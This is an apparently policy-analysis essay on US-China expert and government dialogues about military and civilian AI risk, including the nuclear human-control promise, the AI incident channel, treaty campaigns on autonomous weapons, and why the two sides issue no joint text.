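The former official said that the Chinese participants at first preferred to discuss broad principles. The group then played through a scenario in which a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from "Green-Land" to hit a "Blue-Land" plane and kill the pilot. The players concluded that nobody would believe Green-Land when it called this an accident unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency. That moved the discussion to testing, which was not always friendly. When a Chinese participant proposed a 75% safety level and the Americans objected, he asked whether the harm would be "One dead American?" The former official thought he might have been joking.

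Neither country would let the other investigate an accident involving its forces, so the group worked on standards for how the owner of a weapon should investigate. The standards were meant to let the other side trust the owner to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. The former official considered this one of the most practical ideas in the draft.

CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes the 22 practices in a white paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts worked on for nearly two years. It recommends that militaries test systems in conditions close to those of real operations, continue testing after deployment, and identify possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems. On accidents, it says only that governments and international agencies "should consider establishing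 standards" for investigating them. Even so, American and Chinese experts had produced a shared text on military AI, which the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had not managed to do for their glossaries. Experts find it easier to produce shared texts on civilian subjects. Another American–Chinese group, which discusses semiconductors and other digital issues, endorsed the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

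The Thailand meeting is also the clearest example of how experts brief their governments. The American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before leaving, and had arranged to meet them again afterwards. Former officials also talk informally with old colleagues, "over a beer," as one participant put it, and hope that their Chinese counterparts do the same. The Chinese side has at least one regular route to its government, because CISS does research commissioned by the foreign ministry and other ministries, according to Xiao and colleagues. Some Americans meet Chinese officials directly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations combined its annual security dialogue, held in Guizhou in October 2025, with such meetings, according to the title of its *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*.

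The American experts' informal route into government works best while their former colleagues are still in office. Kahl's former colleagues left in January 2025, and the Treasury now leads the official talks. David Edelman, a Brookings team member who has also served in government, answers that unofficial talks can offer better ideas than official ones, but never better access. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies, and that governments can disown whatever the experts come up with.

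Another worry is espionage. The former official in Thailand assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind, since the aim was to get ideas to Beijing. That is reasonable for ideas about safety, but Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Topics for track IIs* that experts may also reveal what their country's systems can do or help the other side build more dangerous ones.

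At least one more series covers military AI. The Grandview Institute in Beijing and Inter Mediate, a British mediation group, run a dialogue on strategic security that has discussed how AI affects nuclear weapons, according to CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supports it. The participants suggested exploring talks among all five recognized nuclear powers.

### Did the ideas reach the presidents?

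Participants naturally mention the proposals that governments later took up. A fair test has to include the others.

| Subject | Experts | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a topic for official talks | Meetings from October 2019 | Woodside, November 2023 |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Common understanding made public in April 2024 | Lima, November 2024 |
| Testing military AI and investigating accidents | White paper, December 2024 | No known agreement |
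| No AI interference with nuclear command | Kahl's proposal, after Lima | No known agreement |
| Communication about AI incidents | CISS report, June 2026 | Incident channel, September 2026 |

The nuclear promise is the participants' best evidence that their talks influenced the two governments. Seven months before Lima, Brookings reported that the two teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said at the webinar that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not say whether the experts had brought this about. Forrest, the funder, credited the glossary with the progress. That is hard to believe, since neither glossary of August 2024 has an entry on nuclear command. Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, says in PBS's *Fmr National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* that the promise took nearly a year to negotiate, so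 officials must have been working on it well before the glossaries came out.

The American government's declaration of February 2023 had already asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so it did not need the experts to suggest the idea. But the experts could have given it reason to think that China might agree. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the Chinese are inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Hearing retired Chinese officers accept the principle might have encouraged American officials to keep trying. That would count as real influence, but no public document shows that it happened, and the two governments' accounts of Lima do not mention the experts. CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* took Sullivan's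 briefing after the summit as a sign that officials had been talking in far more depth than outsiders knew.

There is less evidence that unofficial talks helped put AI on the presidents' agenda at Woodside. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the list without such talks, because officials first had to feel comfortable recommending so complicated a subject. The participant may be right, but AI might have reached the agenda anyway. ChatGPT had already made it a concern for governments, and two weeks before Woodside both countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain.

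The incident channel followed the experts' proposals most quickly. In the CISS report, Qi Haotian of Peking University recommended a channel limited to establishing whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, faked or spreading, with blame left for later. Each side would send a short notice giving the time, the sector affected, its confidence about who was responsible and the steps taken to contain the problem. Three months later the governments agreed on a channel, but the American side had proposed it, and hotlines between rival powers are an old idea. Qi was also writing about military systems, while the governments have not said what their channel covers.

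The Geneva meeting of May 2024 suggests that the experts had limited influence on the two governments, which had not settled an agenda in advance. By then the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held nine rounds of talks and knew a good deal about what each side wanted to discuss. Yet Ryan Hass, a senior member of the American team, has called the official meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

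After fourteen rounds with many of the same people, the meetings are also open to the criticism that they have become an end in themselves. Xiao concedes that political tension has limited progress and that each new set of American sanctions makes the talks harder. Hass says progress is "very jagged," with some rounds achieving nothing and others a lot. Both sides regard the stable membership as a strength, because newcomers would have to build trust from the beginning. Qi says that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact," but then calls for getting their findings past bureaucratic barriers and into military decision-making, which suggests that much of the work has not reached military decision-makers.

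### The Cold War precedents

Scientists and private citizens ran similar talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. In 1960, Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, organized the Dartmouth Conference to bring together prominent citizens of the two countries. Its third meeting, in Massachusetts, continued through the Cuban missile crisis.

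Historians credit Pugwash mainly with passing technical ideas to governments. In London in 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes," that would detect underground nuclear tests and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three on Soviet territory. The idea had reached him unusually quickly, but the two governments still could not agree on inspections, and the test ban treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests.

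In a second case, which took longer, two American scientists argued at a 1964 Pugwash meeting in India that missile defenses would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending such systems to President Lyndon Johnson. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting them. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista partly credits contacts between scientists for the Soviet change of mind. Skeptics answer that the systems were expensive and worked badly, and that Moscow wanted to hold back a more advanced American program.

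The Dartmouth Conference is harder to connect with any particular agreement. Its founder, Norman Cousins, carried messages between President John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev during the test ban negotiations, but he did so as a private envoy rather than on behalf of the conference.

Soviet authorities approved their country's delegates, and Western critics dismissed the meetings as propaganda for much the same reasons that people now doubt the Chinese experts. Evangelista found that centralized power made the Soviet leadership hard for outsiders to reach but let a leader who accepted an idea turn it into policy quickly. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly says of China that engagement on AI needs a "green light from the top."

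The comparison with Pugwash has limits. Some Pugwash scientists had helped design nuclear weapons and advised their leaders in person, while the Chinese participants whose names are public are mostly scholars of international relations, security and law. Evangelista could also draw on Soviet archives and memoirs that became available around the end of the Cold War. Researchers have no comparable sources on what Chinese leaders thought of the AI talks.

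## Four views of what the talks are worth

Nearly everyone who writes about US–China talks on AI mentions the Geneva meeting of May 2024, which ended without a result. Supporters of talks blame the mismatch between the delegations, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. Critics say the Chinese complaints about chip controls showed what Beijing really wanted. The Chinese government sees those controls as a cause of mistrust between the two countries, so it considered them a proper subject for the talks. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have focused on the United Nations instead.

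### Talk as protection against accidents

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS published their proposal on 4 May 2026, nine days before Trump arrived in Beijing. They worry about a crisis neither government wanted, such as one that begins when drone ships collide. Officers can tell an accident from an attack more easily if they already know how such weapons normally behave. Stokes and Remler think talks can teach them this without holding back either military's technology.

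They would begin with the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima. Trump and Xi would reaffirm it and have working-level experts settle what human control means in practice for nuclear operations. The two governments would then turn to conventional weapons and ask whether new technology calls for different rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire. Norms and standards could come later, starting from the American principles of 2023, and the two militaries would work out the details in their revived talks.

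Stokes and Remler call military AI "the most tractable issue" on the AI agenda, though the two governments have said little about it. They argue that the other subjects are harder because distrust over COVID-19 and China's use of AI against dissidents complicate any discussion of misuse, and companies from the two countries are competing for markets. But neither military gains from a war that starts by mistake. The officials who met in New York in September began instead with civilian risks.

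The CNAS article also addresses two objections. The first is that diplomacy encourages concessions. The article says the United States can also use talks to deliver warnings, including about how it would respond to particular acts. The second is that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China. The article acknowledges China's poor record of compliance, citing a 2015 cybersecurity deal, but says American diplomats would be promoting practices the Pentagon already has.

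MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want something much smaller. Writing for Brookings in July, after the presidents had agreed to a dialogue, they argue that it should be a regular meeting of technical experts from government agencies rather than a negotiation. The experts would compare how they test models before release and keep them under control. The first subjects would be cyberattacks, help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable software that could damage critical infrastructure. The list does not include the armed forces' own use of AI. Each government would then act for its own reasons, without waiting for the other to do the same. They rule out a treaty "or even shared norms," which is where CNAS hopes the talks will lead.

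Their model is the Lima promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In their account, each government already thought this wise, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such a promise needs no enforcement because both governments would keep it anyway. But it also requires no change from either side, so its value would have to come from each government knowing what the other thinks. CNAS credits the promise to "a year of grinding diplomacy," which suggests that the negotiators disagreed about more than when and where to announce it.

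MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They would also leave out China's practice of releasing models for anyone to download, because the Chinese government would see American pressure on that point as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. They think Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for too much when he suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as "autonomous military escalation." Two months later the governments agreed on the AI incident channel, a crisis mechanism without published red lines. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, has proposed a dialogue specifically about incidents.

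The Carnegie Endowment (2026) took a similar position in May, supporting new talks but rejecting any deal that eased US chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. In July it recommended that the two countries compare their tests for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. In an earlier article for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy cited a Cold War precedent in which American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. The comparison is awkward because those techniques served the kind of arms control agreements that MacCarthy does not want here.

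Talks have conservative supporters too. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, argued for them in Townhall (2026) on 14 May, as Trump and Xi met in Beijing. He asked for a single sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared risk, and for each side to designate an official to follow it up. He argues that a threat to both countries can hold an arrangement together "even when there is no trust." Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that the two leading AI countries needed a dialogue about "parameters."

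Supporters of the talks assume that the most likely disaster is one neither government intends. They also expect officials who have exchanged views in calm periods to understand each other better in a crisis. They think the talks have little downside as long as chip controls are kept out of them.

### Promises that favor the side that cheats

Chris McGuire, who wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. During Trump's first term, he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

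McGuire believes that China's leaders worry more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and that they see safety talks as a way to get American technology. The complaints in Geneva confirmed this for him. He finds a similar attitude among Chinese military strategists, who have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages and have blamed Soviet concessions for part of the Soviet Union's decline. China has also never had an experience like the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing in their nuclear negotiations before that crisis, but within nine months of it they signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban.

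McGuire therefore expects China to refuse any limit that would slow its progress, and to break any it accepted, because nobody could check. He considers the Lima promise sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one," the only military field in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The wider promise from Shenzhen that Bessent described to CNBC, as AsiaOne reported, seems to contradict him, but a military can involve humans in every decision without limiting its use of AI.

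McGuire would build up pressure before seeking an agreement. He estimated that China was about eight months behind in AI and would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He argues that closing the loopholes in export controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. In his view, China would then have a reason to want limits on American AI, and would comply with an agreement for fear that superior American systems would catch it cheating. In the meantime, he accepts a dialogue limited to safety.

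An agreement can also do harm, according to *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper that the free-market think tank R Street published the week before the Beijing summit. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers limited their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street expects AI to be even harder to police, because it has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage, and a research program that breaks the rules looks the same as one that follows them.

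Both examples are treaties, so they count more against the campaign for binding rules than against the promises made in Lima and Shenzhen. R Street welcomes voluntary norms, crisis channels and efforts to reach consensus about military AI. It fears that officials who want a summit to produce results will let the talks lead to limits on American companies.

*The Trump–Xi Summit*, a Heritage Foundation paper by Harding and Smith (2026), offers a more recent record, covering what China did after the Busan meeting of October 2025. China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised and had suspended the rules it had agreed to suspend. Outsiders can easily see both. It was slower to act on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, where its crackdowns come and go, and to restore normal trade at the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker. If the pattern holds, China would be least reliable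 about promises on software inside its armed forces, which outsiders cannot see. Harding and Smith want American leaders to use summits to check on old promises, and they oppose any easing of chip controls.

Suspicion in Congress is bipartisan. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told a hearing that it was "essential for the United States to maintain a decisive lead" in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. He was talking about chip smuggling, but anyone who prioritizes that lead has reason to see diplomacy as a distraction.

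Most of these critics would let the talks continue but object to relying on the results. Blumenthal comes closest to opposing the talks outright. The critics' case assumes that neither side can detect cheating and that Washington would feel more bound by a promise than Beijing, presumably because Congress and the press would expose an American breach. If Washington could detect cheating, R Street's examples would be much less persuasive and McGuire would have less reason to wait for a bigger lead.

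### Nothing short of a treaty

Campaigners for a treaty are concerned with the people autonomous weapons might kill, most of whom have no say in talks between Washington and Beijing. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, as well as those that deliberately target people. These bans would be much broader than the one China proposed in 2022.

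In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026). They repeated the appeal in August 2026 and warned that machines targeting humans on their own would cross a "moral red line," according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Campaigners argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without such machines in mind, and that the weapons will be harder to regulate once they are common. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed."

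Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2013, when they called for an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts later took over. Its most recent mandate was to draft elements of an "instrument" without "prejudging its nature," according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. This allowed governments that wanted a treaty to work on the same text as those that didn't. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. By then, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

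The CCW's members had to decide at a review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol." At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions," without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Russia still objected, and by 3:30 a.m. the draft no longer included that phrase and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate."

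Under the resulting mandate for 2027 and 2028, states will draft the text before deciding whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can still block a binding protocol at that point. The United States argued for voluntary norms, and Russia said that existing law already covers these weapons. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that some would see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

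Treaty supporters have many states on their side. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

The conference also overlapped with the Shenzhen summit. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarizing the Guardian's report, says that the United States mentioned discussions between Trump and Xi that week about human control over autonomous weapons but remained reluctant to accept a treaty. This gives some support to Bessent's account of Shenzhen, but like his account, it comes from the American side. Campaigners have reason to worry, because Washington can cite an unwritten promise to Beijing in response to anyone asking for binding law.

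Løvold concludes that states wanting such law will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Neither the United States nor China has joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind either country at first, so its supporters would have to hope that stigma changed how the two countries behaved.

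### Beijing's conditions

The Chinese government says it wants dialogue but that American policy makes dialogue harder. It has objected to technology restrictions since its 2021 paper on military AI, and it still wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing military AI.

Beijing has a serious argument that a government trying to keep another country's AI industry behind cannot easily present itself as that country's partner in safety. If the leading power also writes the safety rules, those rules may preserve its lead. McGuire's article gives Chinese officials some reason to think so, since it recommends widening the US lead until China accepts limits. Washington would have less control over the terms at the United Nations, where China can expect support from many developing countries.

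Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai gives one of the fullest expert versions of this case. As aisafetychina summarizes her argument, if each country seeks security through technological advantage, both may become less secure. She supports exchanges on incident reporting and model testing, and red lines for AI in nuclear command. But she says that China would not accept a passive role in review or compliance systems "defined unilaterally by the US," and she warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian technology and scientific exchange. She also wants developing countries included. A commentary on the May summit from Fudan, where Cai helps run an AI governance center, also discusses chip export controls first, but it identifies the meeting's main value as a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and keeping the dialogue going.

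Other Chinese experts put less weight on conditions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and joint or parallel exercises. Such projects would suit MacCarthy and Schonander. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the Lima promise to Britain, France and Russia and then take it to the United Nations, while the United States and China worked out more detailed ways to assess and control the risks.

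An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead the world toward effective rules. This view is hard to reconcile with Cai's warning against a closed club of technological powers, and it gives the United Nations a smaller role than the foreign ministry does.

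China's formal position on autonomous weapons is closer to the treaty campaign's than the US position is. The Guardian listed China among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol, or willingness to accept one, at the November conference. But China's own proposal is so narrow that its support for a protocol gives little indication of which weapons it would give up.

Beijing's case depends on the assumption that American pressure is a bigger obstacle to firmer promises than China's own military plans. Washington has not tested this consistently. Trump loosened chip controls in December 2025 by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, but his administration tightened them again days before the Shenzhen summit.

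### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to five questions:

1. Do the talks end without a joint text because the governments disagree about military AI, or because quarrels over chips and the role of the United Nations get in the way?
2. What does a promise of human control require a commander or a weapons designer to do?
3. Do governments behave differently after making a promise that nobody will enforce?
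4. Could either government find out whether the other was keeping a promise about military AI?
5. When something goes wrong, will the other side answer the call, and will the caller believe what it hears?

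## Why the talks end without a joint text

The United States and China can write a joint text when they want one, even when relations are bad. On the eve of the Woodside meeting, their climate envoys published the Sunnylands Statement, a joint document on cutting emissions. In May 2025, at the height of the tariff war, their trade negotiators issued a joint statement in Geneva lowering tariffs on both sides. Bad relations alone therefore cannot explain why the two countries have no such text on AI.

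Five explanations are in circulation, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Washington wants narrow risk reduction, while Beijing wants recognition and relief from export controls | Each side's readouts lead with its own demands, and American concessions on chips bring China closer to signing |
| The wrong agencies attend | Well-matched delegations achieve more than mismatched ones |
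| Governments tie the talks to Taiwan and chips | Talks stop after arms sales and new chip rules, whatever the agenda |
| Neither side wants to limit a weapon whose value it does not know | The two sides sign texts that limit nothing and refuse those that limit something |
| Critics at home punish a signature | Leaders sign more once they have no election to face |

### What each side wants

*In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports complaints from Geneva that fit the first explanation well. The Americans objected to misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to "restrictions and pressure." Yet Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that both sides acknowledged great opportunities, serious risks and a need for global governance. Both had endorsed much the same points six months earlier, at the AI safety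 summit in Britain. They could have published a bland joint paragraph in Geneva, but it would have given neither of them anything new.

Beijing's aims extend beyond AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* concluded that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and get Washington to restrain Taiwan. The Heritage Foundation (2026) had expected much the same before the visit. Recognition also matters to Beijing. When Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced the AI dialogue on 19 May, he described the two countries as "two leading AI powers" with a duty to improve governance for everyone, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A dialogue between equals gives Beijing some of that recognition even if it produces no text, while Washington can pursue Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away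 from terrorists without making any statement about China's rank.

There has been only one rough test of whether easing chip controls would help produce a joint text. Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in December 2025, and the Beijing summit five months later produced no joint text on AI. This shows little, because neither government presented the chips as part of a deal for a text. The H200 may also have been a weak incentive. Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" for it as China tried to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times before the September summit argued that further American curbs would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. If Beijing agrees with them, Washington would have to offer much better chips to get anything in return, which neither party in Congress would like.

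The two governments' different aims help explain why they have so little to put in a joint text. They explain less about its form, since the climate and trade negotiators also had different aims and still signed joint texts.

### Who was in the room in Geneva

Two diagnoses of the Geneva meeting contradict each other. MacCarthy and Schonander believe the discussion drifted into politics and trade because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds generalists on both sides and notes that China did not put its foreign ministry's arms control department in charge.

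Neither account quite matches the list of participants in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese delegation included the Cyberspace Administration, which clears generative AI services for public release, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which works on technical standards. The state planning commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office also took part. Though a diplomat led the delegation, it therefore included officials who routinely deal with AI companies.

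Both delegations had the expertise to explain their governments' policies but little authority to change them. Asia Society judges that the Chinese foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the planning commission, the regulators or the People's Liberation Army. Tarun Chhabra, who led for the White House, could reach the president through Jake Sullivan, but the Commerce Department writes the chip rules that the Chinese delegation complained about, and the Pentagon decides how American forces use AI.

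The public accounts of the meeting name nobody from either military, which casts doubt on MacCarthy and Schonander's description of it as focused on military applications. The American statement gives the meeting's subject as "risk and safety." If Washington did hope to discuss weapons, the absence of military representatives was a bigger problem than the shortage of Chinese engineers.

Asia Society calls the general problem an "expertise-authority gap." The American government's main testers of advanced models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. AI companies cooperate with the center voluntarily, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes, some of which test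 models, but it does no testing itself. If both governments sent their best testers to the next session, the testers would understand each other but could promise very little.

When Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York in September 2026, they had ample authority but no known AI specialists with them. Within a week the two governments had announced the AI incident channel, but they had not defined an incident, which is the kind of work specialists would do. The choice of agencies thus seems to affect how detailed a result is, and senior negotiators make a result more likely. But neither the Geneva talks nor the New York talks led to a joint text.

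Asia Society also blames the generalist staffing for the Geneva channel's failure to survive the change of president. That is possible, but a new administration with other priorities might have dropped a channel staffed by engineers just as readily.

### The suspended nuclear consultations

A meeting in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before Woodside, is a better test of the agency explanation because each side was represented by the head of the office responsible for the subject. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, received Sun Xiaobo, who headed the arms control department of China's foreign ministry. It was their governments' first meeting of this kind in almost five years. The American side asked for more openness about China's growing nuclear arsenal and for practical steps to reduce the risks from nuclear weapons and in space.

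These well-matched delegations did no better than the ones in Geneva. In May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, Stewart's superior, told a Senate hearing that China had neither responded to the American proposals nor agreed to meet again. On 17 July the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussion of another round, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's lead in refusing to talk about arms control while other disputes continued.

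This is the clearest case of Beijing tying talks on strategic weapons to Taiwan, but Taiwan may not have caused the breakdown. The consultations had already been stalled for months, and Washington wanted them more than Beijing did. China had the smaller arsenal and would have given away more by being open about it, so it lost little by suspending the talks in protest.

China had suspended formal nuclear consultations over US arms sales to Taiwan, but another sale did not stop it from agreeing to a statement on AI. In late October 2024 the State Department approved a sale worth about $2 billion that included an advanced air defense system. Three weeks later, in Lima, Xi accepted the sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though the consultations were still suspended.

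The Shenzhen summit of November 2026 supports the same conclusion. The chip restrictions that the Commerce Department had issued that Monday took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug but reported that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was unresolved. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions, and called for coordination on AI safety in the same meeting.

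Beijing appears to suspend talks when it has little to lose. A summit with Trump could affect tariffs and the trade truce, and China was hosting that week's gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. Linking talks to other issues can therefore decide whether a meeting happens, but it does little to explain why a meeting that ends in agreement produces no joint text.

### Unknown weapons and critics at home

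Neither military knows how much AI will help it in a war, or which uses will matter most. Either government may therefore refuse even a reasonable limit, because it might be giving up an advantage it has not yet discovered. This explanation fits Lima, where both governments accepted a limit on a decision that neither wanted to hand to a machine anyway. It also fits Bessent's description of the Shenzhen promise. He told CNBC that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The word "major" leaves each government free to decide what to exempt.

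The September statements are harder to explain this way. They set up a dialogue and a line of communication, neither of which restricts any weapons, but the two governments still published separate statements.

Domestic criticism could explain the lack of a joint text, since critics can object to any document that bears both leaders' names. The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* advised Trump that no agreement was better than one that traded lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. It also advised him to make clear that decisions on Taiwan, including arms sales, would not become bargaining chips. Because Taiwan is on the agenda of every summit, a signed text on any subject would lead people to ask what Trump had given up for it.

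Trump himself had made a joint text harder to agree on. Shortly before the state visit, he dismissed fears about the existential risks of AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews. Chinese-backed media had meanwhile accused Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Each government would have had to explain why it was now signing a text with the country these fears were said to help. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who warned against global governance after the September deal, also rejected any "globalist scheme of control," Stan reported.

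The Lima meeting counts against this explanation. Biden had two months left in office and no more elections to face, so critics could hardly have punished him. He and Xi still published the nuclear sentence in two separate documents. Biden may have thought that Trump would be more likely to keep a loose understanding than a joint statement with Biden's name on it, but there is no public evidence of that. Trump's negotiators signed the joint tariff statement of May 2025 during a much louder political fight.

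### One text, published twice

The American and Chinese announcements of September 2026 have almost the same wording. The American version below comes from the White House's fact sheet, and the Chinese one from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
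| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Officials almost certainly negotiated a common wording for these sentences, which each government then adapted, because two press offices working independently would not have written them. If so, the two governments produced a joint text but chose not to publish it as one, which makes it harder to argue that they cannot agree on wording.

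The most visible change is the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Yang and Wang's Chinese report on the Shenzhen meeting consistently uses "super intelligence" (超级智能) for Trump's remarks and the ordinary word for AI (人工智能) for Xi's. A joint text would have required either Trump to give up a name he had just announced at the United Nations or Xi to adopt it.

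Separate documents also let each government choose what to put around the shared sentences. According to ABC News, the American fact sheet announced that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and mentioned continuing work on American concerns about the supply of rare earths. The Chinese list omits both but includes the two countries' alliance in the Second World War and a pair of giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Its closing paragraph, outside the eight numbered items, mentions the planned memorandum on military crisis communication alongside the search for the remains of missing American servicemen, so Beijing could announce the memorandum without connecting it to AI.

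A government can even leave the announcement to the other side. China formally announced the AI dialogue after the Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement, though Bessent had discussed the plan with reporters. In November, it was Bessent who disclosed a military promise that the Chinese accounts left out.

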